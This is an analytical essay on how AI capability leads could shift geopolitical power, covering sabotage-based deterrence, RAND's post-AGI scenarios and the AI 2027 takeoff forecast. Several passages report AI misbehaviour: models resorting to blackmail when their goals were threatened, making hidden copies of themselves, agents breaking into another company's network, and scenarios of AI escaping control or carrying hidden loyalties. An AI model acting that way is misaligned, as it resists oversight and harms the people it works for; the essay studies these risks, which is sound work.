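The same ability also helps defenders. A company can search the complete code of its own software for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. But defenders have to install the fixes, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to do this. An attacker with a brief lead could therefore do considerable damage to weak targets and still leave armies and governments functioning.

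Claude Mythos's capability lead alarmed officials within weeks and gave Anthropic, and then Washington, influence over other organisations' security. No government fell or lost control of its territory, and at least one rival had an equivalent model within weeks. This is good evidence that AI capability can quickly bring political influence, but it doesn't show that it can bring dominance as quickly.

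### From hacking to AGI

A lead in hacking is a poor guide to what would follow AGI. Like mathematics and programming, hacking suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check the results immediately. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its comparison of open and closed models.

Mythos Preview was still a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its coding and reasoning abilities, which are useful for much other work. The jump in April is therefore some evidence of broader progress, but only weak evidence about judgement in research or in running an organisation.

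An AGI could also give its owner an advantage that is much harder to remove. Programmers can fix a software flaw, often within days, but no software update would let a country match a rival that designs better weapons or runs its economy more efficiently. If the AI could do AI research, its owner might use it to extend the lead. Anthropic's models were already helping with AI research in April, but not enough to stop OpenAI from matching the first Mythos Preview almost immediately. The speed of OpenAI's response is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company could catch up with a rival that had fully automated its research.

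Governments may also find it harder to recognise a lead of that kind. Officials already knew what a cyberattack was and had specialised agencies that could test Mythos. The June executive order defines the models it covers by their hacking abilities. A model that was no better at hacking than its predecessors but could do the work of an entire AI laboratory might fall outside the order.

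## How the prospect of a decisive lead could cause conflict

A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may attack out of fear alone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to turn that fear into restraint. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any state close to a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation would discourage every state from seeking a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

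### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival would have reason to stop the leader's project whether or not the leader could control the superintelligence it built. A leader in control might overwhelm other countries as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and a superintelligence out of control would also endanger the rival. The rival's options range from covert interference to physical attack. A leader who understands this should conclude that racing for a monopoly would only get its own project disabled.

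This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, because states only have to recognise their position. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is the default because AI projects are already easy to spy on and disrupt. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead leaves it out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

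### When striking first looks cheaper

An example with invented numbers shows why a rival might attack. Only the proportions matter. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it became subordinate to the leader. If it sabotaged the leader, it would lose 15, counting the leader's likely retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and would have a 50% chance of keeping the leader from dominance.

Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will become dominant if nobody interferes. Waiting has an expected loss of 100p. Sabotage has an expected loss of 15 + 50p, because it fails half the time and the danger remains.

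| Rival's estimate of p | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of sabotage | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 17.5 | Wait |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 40% | 40 | 35 | Sabotage |
| 80% | 80 | 55 | Sabotage |

This calculation depends on the rival's estimate of the chance of dominance, whatever the true chance is. Suppose AI progress is in fact gradual and the leader could never dominate anyone. A rival that put the chance at 40% would still attack, accepting a loss of 15 to prevent something that was never going to happen. The leader, which may have had no plan to dominate, would then have to decide how to retaliate.

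Two governments with the same estimate of the danger could choose differently only because one of them expects a fast takeoff. If both see a 40% chance that the leader will become dominant, the one that expects a gradual takeoff can wait until it knows whether this is about to happen, and attack only if it is. Its expected loss is then 26 (a 40% chance of losing 15 and then facing an even chance of losing another 100), which is less than the 35 it would lose by attacking at once. The one that expects takeoff to last a few weeks can't wait, because by the time it knew, the leader might be able to block an attack.

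RAND exercises offer some evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The belief may not have caused this preference, since people who favour tough policies might also be more likely to believe in such an advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a state could attack because it fears a rival is about to achieve a disarming strike with AI, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

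Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of p low. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

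The rival's expected loss of 15 from sabotage in the example depends heavily on the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the rival loses 5 from sabotage itself, which also carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 1,000. That risk adds 10, for a total of 15. If the risk were 5%, the expected loss would be 55, more than the 50 that sabotage could save the rival even if the leader were certain to dominate. A rational rival would then never attack, and a leader who knew this could ignore the threat. MAIM therefore works only if sabotage is dangerous enough for the leader to take seriously but safe enough for a rival to carry out.

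### What rivals could see

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability as they would planes or missiles, and that the tests researchers use to measure it are imprecise. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only place the speed-up there between 1.3 and 3 times, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

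Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting, though they describe this idea as speculative. Such a system could examine a project on site and report only whether it broke the agreed limits, without revealing any code.

The point about spying holds best today, while AI companies' security is poor. A government about to try for a monopoly would tighten security first, so its rivals would have the least information when they most needed it. They might also take the sudden secrecy as proof that it was seeking a monopoly, even if it only wanted to prevent theft. Inspections would help, but the leading country would have to admit inspectors before the crisis began.

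Rivals would also have to agree on what they were looking for. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps, with no obvious moment at which an attack becomes justified. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that run everyday AI services, and they expect inspections to make this easier. But the same data centre can serve customers at one time and run automated researchers at another. Deciding how much progress is too much is harder still. By Anthropic's count, AI already leads about a quarter of its research. It isn't clear why a rival should tolerate AI leading 50% of a lab's research but attack at 60%, and a leader that had to guess the threshold might cross it by accident.

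### Dispersed computing and escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat itself implausible in an earlier commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr summarises their objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

A leader might try to protect its computers by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues say an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could interfere during the years of construction. These are good objections to building one giant underground site, but they are less convincing against a leader that spreads its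 work over many ordinary sites, although dispersal might slow the training of a single large system.

Sabotage also only delays the leader. If a rival four months behind sets the leader back six months while continuing its own work, it will be two months ahead, and the former leader will have the same reason to attack. The delay could be useful if both governments used it to negotiate, but they would be worse off than before if they used it to prepare the next attack.

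The threat of sabotage could even encourage a race. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. A leading state that expected to reach superintelligence in three months and to be sabotaged in four would have a strong reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and colleagues take several precautions against escalation from the Cold War. They want governments to spell out the steps between espionage and open attack, so that nobody mistakes an operation against one AI project for the start of a general war. They would put large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They also think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and hope that inspections would confine any conflict to AI projects.

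Hidden sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it also deters less, because a government that blames a technical fault for its failed project will try again. If the rival acts openly, the government learns that racing invites sabotage but comes under pressure to retaliate. Mueller notes that a state hoping to protect its projects by threatening retaliation may not know whom to punish.

Mazarr's most basic objection is to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither gained by attacking first and both could wait. Under MAIM, a state gains by attacking before its rival secures a decisive lead. He expects the two sides to watch each other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues could answer, correctly, that losing a data centre is far less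 terrible than losing a city, but the conflict stays limited only if the country that lost the data centre chooses not to retaliate.

Some of these criticisms also conflict with each other. If sabotage is as hard as Mazarr and his colleagues say, it is unlikely to happen and can't be very destabilising. Their argument is more consistent if it means that a frightened government might misjudge its chances and launch an attack that has little chance of working.

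### The danger of a long wait

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, thinks the years of uncertainty before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. In the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another because outsiders can't tell defence from preparation for attack. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This uncertainty could be worse with AI, because much of the progress is in private code and data, and the companies developing it don't always follow their governments' plans.

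Kreps concludes that a faster path to AGI could be safer if others could observe it. Published test results and information about computing power and the energy use of data centres would, in her view, be enough for others to follow progress without full openness. She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and even enemies might come to share some predictions.

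Her case for speed depends on how much risk each year carries. If a state has a 5% chance each year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack is 64% over 20 years but only 23% over five. But if racing raised the annual risk to 20%, the chance over five years would be 67%, so shortening the wait would not reduce the total risk.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, expects speed to add to the danger. He argues that companies in a close race already cut corners on safety, and that a state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first. Kreps accepts that a state that was open about its progress could lose out to one that kept secrets, and she suspects China might see an advantage in secrecy. Her argument still supports openness much more clearly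 than speed. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the period of uncertainty could be long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people can do on a computer. If he is right, moving faster could shorten that period only a little.

### An exercise in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in the summer of 2025, describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players went through such a race. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, when the year in the game was 2026, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the world's most advanced chips.

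The players never fought that war. Breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, and at that stage no team spent any of its resources on safety research. One team then released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

The exercise shows how mistrust can lead well-informed people to race even after a moderator has warned them of the consequences, but it gives no evidence about how likely those consequences are. The organisation that runs the game believes very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and it built both beliefs into the rules. Its staff admit the game is a flawed tool for prediction, and the moderator told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong. The moderator also introduced the Taiwan crisis, though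 Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over the island more likely.

Jake Sullivan, National Security Adviser under President Biden, told TIME that from 2022 US officials also held exercises in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

### Other ways to lower the risk

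Some alternatives to MAIM are meant to make an attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States neither to race to AGI nor to try to slow its development. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve.

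In the earlier example, a leader that halved the chance of successful sabotage would double the rival's threshold for attacking, from a 30% chance of subordination to 60%. A rival whose own defences halved the harm from falling behind would also double its threshold. Together, these changes would push the threshold above 100%, so the rival would never gain by attacking. But defences take time to build. A rival that saw the leader's defences going up might attack before they were finished, and it might suspect that the leader wanted protection in order to race. Resilience would also remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies.

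Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He is optimistic mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives anyone the chance to dominate. If he is wrong, the promises would come under most strain when one side was about to pull ahead.

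In September RAND published a third approach. Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, sets out seven basic strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unsettled assumptions. He recommends "freedom of action", which means building American advantage while avoiding an early or late commitment that would close off other options. This is sensible when nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, but it is less reassuring to a rival, because the United States could still choose to race.

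*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. It divides the competition between two countries into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The country that is behind should be most tempted to attack in the second phase, when it may still be able to prevent a monopoly. But CNAS warns that the phases might blur together, in which case neither government would know which one it was in.

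The think tank CNAS wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AGI and to track its progress. It also recommends that US officials rehearse when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension. The tension is severe here because Chinese officials who learned of the intervention plans would have good reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

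Rendall and colleagues object to racing itself, arguing that a country that races risks losing to its rival, starting a war or losing control of its own AI. These risks can increase one another. They cite a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A government under that pressure would have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, which would alarm its rivals further.

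They also think the belief in a race may be largely American. China doesn't appear set on reaching superintelligence first, at least in public, and the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. CNAS gives a more mixed picture of China's position, in which AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. If American leaders acted on an exaggerated view of China's intentions, they could provoke China into racing.

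Rendall and colleagues would start with joint research on AI safety. This might succeed even if wider agreements failed, and it would make whoever first built superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. Root's RAND model of the race, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), offers some theoretical support, because conditions for cooperation can arise when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control. But a shared danger restrains only governments that believe in it, and officials who doubt that AI could escape control may worry only about losing the race.

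### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Five days later, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue. The White House said they would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

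In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue with China now existed. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected further progress in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi for the third time that year.

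After that meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement, so the claim rests on one American official's account. VOA describes a conversation between the leaders but mentions no formal session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether one took place by the November deadline.

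If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could use the warning channel to tell Beijing before anyone mistook the break-in for a government attack. But the warning might come late, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

Neither government would learn from a channel for accidents how close the other was to superintelligence. They would learn more from advice on testing, but a government can explain how it tests models without revealing the results. The measures Bessent described also include no promise to leave the other country's AI projects alone, which is the first step in Mazarr's plan, and no inspections of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues want.

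## RAND's scenarios of who would hold power after AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures. In most of them, the American and Chinese governments are still in charge once AGI exists, as their officials assume in current negotiations. The report defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. It assumes that such AI is possible and would transform the world, so it offers no evidence on whether capability will jump.

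### How RAND built the scenarios

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The interviewees saw an earlier, simpler set of outcomes, in which humans kept AGI under control, governments halted it, AI itself took over, one country or alliance dominated, or the world fell into anarchy. The team used the interviewees' answers and further reading to write the final eight scenarios.

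RAND chose its scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their probability, so you can't judge how likely an outcome is from the number of scenarios that include it. RAND also acknowledges that it mainly interviewed AI experts, who may pay too much attention to technology and too little to other influences on politics.

The scenarios differ in whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and in how AGI affects international power. AGI could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because something halts its development. These two dimensions affect each other. For example, export controls on chips can reduce the number of developers, and cheaper training can make it harder for any country to dominate.

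The last column of the table re-sorts RAND's outcomes by who ends up holding power.

| Scenario | What happens | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it fastest and restrict their rivals' access to chips. | An existing power, strengthened |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. | Some power moves to another state |
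| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads widely. Companies, criminals and political radicals use it for their own ends, and governments struggle to respond. | Some power moves to companies and small groups |
| The Corked Bottle | After a serious AI accident, governments agree to restrict AGI, but the United States and China both evade the treaty. | The existing powers, much as before |
| The New '90s | American companies develop AGI in close partnership with their government, and foreign rivals are more than a year behind. | An existing power, strengthened |
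| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI helps China control its population and gain influence abroad, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. | Power moves to another state |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems cooperate to escape human control, and people depend on them too much to switch them off. | AI systems |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, which could start a wider war. | Undecided |

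None of the eight scenarios contains a power vacuum in the strict sense, where authority collapses and nobody replaces it. The Wild Frontier comes closest. In it, AGI spreads beyond any government's control because export controls fail, thieves steal models, developers publish them, or AGI proves easier to build than expected. Governments then face many new dangers at once and lose power relative to other groups, but they still exist and use AGI too.

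The anarchy that interviewees considered went further. RAND described it to them as a "neomedieval" world of weakened states, fragmented societies and informal warfare. Even that isn't quite a power vacuum, since medieval Europe had many lords, bishops and towns with overlapping claims to authority. A world of AGI-equipped companies and militias might look similar.

The "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario could end in a power vacuum if a nuclear war destroyed the governments involved, but RAND's account stops before any war is over. Nuclear weapons would be the cause of such a collapse, and AI would only be the reason someone used them.

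### Power for individuals and for AI systems

RAND has no scenario in which a company's chief executive or a few officials take over a country, a possibility that Negele and colleagues discuss in their paper on Europe and AGI. Conspirators in an ordinary coup need many people to obey them, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. AGI systems could be secretly and completely loyal to one person. Negele and colleagues call such systems "sleeper agents", but note that the arguments that AGI could enable a coup are still mostly theoretical.

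Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. If AI replaced most workers, wages might collapse while income flowed to the owners of chips, models and data. Negele and colleagues think this could gradually make it harder for democratic institutions to restrain those owners.

RAND distinguishes two ways in which AI systems themselves could gain power. A system with harmful goals might seize control, or people might come to depend on AI so much that they could no longer supervise it. As evidence for the first danger, RAND cites Anthropic's finding that AI agents sometimes resorted to blackmail when they perceived a threat to their goals, and Apollo Research's finding that models could take steps such as making hidden copies of themselves.

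These results are good evidence that an AI system can act against its owner's wishes, but weak evidence for The AGI Coup, which also requires many systems to work together and overcome governments. Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how the systems would do this.

In all these cases somebody or something takes power. A true vacuum might arise in at least three ways.

### Dependence on one company

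A government might hand its pension payments, military supplies and internal communications to one company's AI, then dismiss the staff who did that work. If the service stopped, ministers could still issue orders, but few remaining staff would know how to carry them out.

Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 crisis games on the economic and social effects of AGI. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players repeatedly worried about AI companies as powerful as governments. They also expected income tax revenue to fall as AI replaced workers, just when the public needed more support. A government in that position might depend on the same few companies for both revenue and administration.

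For a coup to leave a power vacuum, the company would have to be able to disable the government but unable or unwilling to replace it. A long technical failure or a bankruptcy is therefore more likely than a coup to cause a vacuum.

The main counterargument is that states control what an AI company needs. Its data centres stand on a state's territory and use electricity that officials can cut off. Courts can transfer its property, and police can arrest its executives. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company obeyed the same evening. A government that seized a data centre would still need engineers to run it, but it could pay the existing staff or order them to stay.

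This argument is much weaker for a government whose supplier is abroad. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. French or German police could seize a local data centre, but not the American ones on which most of a service might run. Even so, such a government would probably become dependent on Washington, which would not leave a power vacuum.

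A government can also protect itself by keeping a second AI supplier and enough trained staff to run basic services. The second supplier's AI wouldn't have to be the best in the world, because services such as paying pensions don't require superintelligence.

### Weapons that spread faster than policing

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that citizens obey the state in exchange for security. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) applies his theory to computer security. On this view, citizens have less reason to obey a state that can't protect them.

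Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could produce an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy as other groups gain AGI, or a "despotic Leviathan", a state with far greater powers of surveillance and control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that, by default, AI will cause slower governments to fragment or shrink to a few core functions.

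Policing could fail even if the police got no worse at it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million people able to carry out a devastating attack tries to each year, and that police stop 90% of them. If 10 million people are able to, there are ten attempts a year and one succeeds. If that number grows to a billion, there are 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. To keep successful attacks to one a year, police would then have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

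Controlling who has the AI would be difficult. Negele and colleagues point out that users can remove some of the safeguards on downloadable models by training them further, and that companies' security may not prevent the theft of closed models. In 2026, downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But an attacker with a design for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and some practical skill, and police can watch for people acquiring them. Hackers face fewer such obstacles.

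More danger could also strengthen the state. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* notes that Hobbes's state benefits when citizens still fear what would happen without it. After an attack, frightened people may accept more surveillance and give the government more power if nobody else seems better able to protect them. AI could help the police use that power.

Other institutions might take over some of the work. *AI and Leviathan Part II* observes that liberal democracies already leave much surveillance and regulation to private organisations, for example through workplace rules and credit scores. Insurers and banks could refuse to deal with anyone who ran dangerous AI without safeguards. Rules would still be enforced, though citizens might dislike this arrangement.

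Governments that distrust each other also have a common interest in stopping such attacks. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could manage the misuse of AGI alone. The two countries agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, though agreeing on that is much easier than jointly tracking down terrorists.

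Existing weak states suggest that a loss of authority is usually partial. The term "absent Leviathan" comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their example. The Congolese state has been weak for decades, but it still has a government in Kinshasa, and armed groups rule parts of the east. Cheap AI weapons might do more damage more quickly than those groups' rifles, but a similar division of control seems more likely than a country where nobody has any authority.

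### Officials and soldiers replaced by AI

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence may have restrained governments more than elections did. If AI collected the taxes and robots did the fighting, a general strike or an army mutiny would no longer stop a ruler.

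The most obvious result is a ruler who is harder to remove. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares such a government to those funded by oil, such as Saudi Arabia's and Oman's. It exaggerates by claiming that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of either. But both are useful examples, because their ruling families have held power for generations without depending heavily on taxes.

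AI could also give dictators more honest advice. Subordinates often tell dictators what they want to hear, but Pavel and colleagues imagine AGI advisers that are both loyal and truthful. Such advisers would make the regime more stable, though it is uncertain whether anyone could build them.

A power vacuum would arise only if the AI administration failed after replacing human officials. A ruler might die without leaving anyone else authority over the systems, or two ministers might each control half of a robot army. Human administrations can survive a lot of trouble at the top because thousands of officials know their jobs and keep doing them, but if every tax office and barracks ran on the same AI, one fault could stop them all.

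This is a good reason to expect an automated state to be more fragile, but a government would have to automate itself very thoroughly first. Officials and soldiers would have to help install the systems that would replace them, and many would object while they still had the power to. Legislators could require human crews for weapons and human signatures on important orders. A ruler who feared that an AI company had built a hidden loyalty to itself into the systems would also have a selfish reason to keep some people in these jobs.

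### Would the collapse be immediate?

Each of these routes has several steps between an AI capability existing and a government losing authority. AI could greatly shorten some of them.

| Route | What has to happen | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one company | The government gives essential work to the company's AI. | Partly. Better AI is easier to install, but officials still have to approve it. |
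| | The government loses the staff and systems that could replace it. | A little. This depends mainly on decisions about jobs and budgets. |
| | The service stops. | Yes. This could take minutes. |
| | The government fails to restore or replace the service, and nobody else takes charge. | Partly. AI could obstruct the repairs or speed them up. |
| Widespread weapons | Many people obtain a dangerous model. | Yes. Copying software can take hours. |
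| | Some of them prepare and carry out attacks. | Yes for hacking, less for weapons that need physical production. |
| | Police repeatedly fail to stop them. | Partly. AI helps both sides. |
| | Citizens stop obeying the government, and nobody else takes charge. | Partly. Propaganda could speed up the loss of trust. |
| Replaced officials and soldiers | AI and robots take over offices and armed forces. | Yes for office work, but factories limit the supply of robots. |
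| | The government dismisses most of the people. | A little. Opposition could delay it for years. |
| | The systems fail or divide between rivals. | Yes. This could take minutes. |
| | Nobody can restore command. | Partly. Repairs might need people who have left. |

A collapse could therefore look sudden even if its causes built up over years. For example, a government might spend a decade replacing its staff and then, in one afternoon, lose the ability to pay anyone.

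For the two routes that begin with automation, a fast takeoff may be less dangerous than a gradual one. If superintelligence arrived within months of AGI, most governments would still have their clerks, soldiers and paper procedures because they would have had no time to replace them. A slow transition would give them years to become dependent on AI. The exception is a government that already relied heavily on weaker AI before the takeoff.

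Widespread weapons could cause trouble sooner, particularly through hacking. But this scenario requires many people to have similar capabilities, which conflicts with the idea that whoever builds AGI first gains an overwhelming lead. Those capabilities could still spread later if someone stole the leader's model, though by then the leader might have built defences.

A foreign attack would skip many of the slow steps. A country with a decisive lead might disable a rival's communications and kill its leaders within a day, then decide not to occupy it or find that it couldn't. This scenario is the strongest case for an immediate power vacuum, but it would require a huge military advantage and a victor with no workable plan for afterward. Local officials and army commanders would also probably try to take charge within days.

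RAND's games on social unrest give some reason to expect governments to react slowly. In seven two-hour sessions, players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited anger over AI and lost jobs, then escalated to attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. It warns that such a campaign could destroy public trust faster than the United States could react. But the games' designers chose how the attack unfolded, and confusion in Washington would not by itself shut down courts or police stations.

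## How forecasters weigh fast and slow paths

RAND did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Other forecasters give dates and odds, but mostly for when AGI will arrive. They rarely estimate how fast a takeoff would then be.

The most detailed forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors set the story in 2027 because they thought AGI was more likely to arrive that year than in any other, although their median dates were somewhat later.

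### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which does all the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at this work, and then by AI that is superintelligent in every field.

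Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) timed these stages in *Takeoff Forecast* by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI or extra chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The dates below assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The brackets give 80% intervals.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Forecast date | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed-up of software research |
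|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1 million) | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 times |

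The four-year estimate in the first row excludes a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The coder would speed up research only fivefold, even if it wrote code about 100 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about 13 months. The last stage accounts for 95 of those years, which would take four and a half months at 250 times the human pace and about two and a half weeks at 2,000 times. If the superintelligent researcher sped up research only 25-fold and the pace stayed there, the last stage would take almost four years. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied substantially on intuition. For the first stage, their simulation gave about three and a half months, while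 a combination of four forecasts from the company FutureSearch gave six and a half.

One objection is that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. A commenter in the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* raises this but adds that the milestones can be read as allowing for it. The "superhuman coder" milestone requires an AI to beat every research engineer at every engineering task, including any that would otherwise hold up the rest. On that reading, an AI that excelled at most tasks but was poor at one would not yet qualify, and the milestone could come much later than average test scores suggested.

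### Theft, rivalry and failed diplomacy

Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe how governments react in their scenario. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, but the attacks do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

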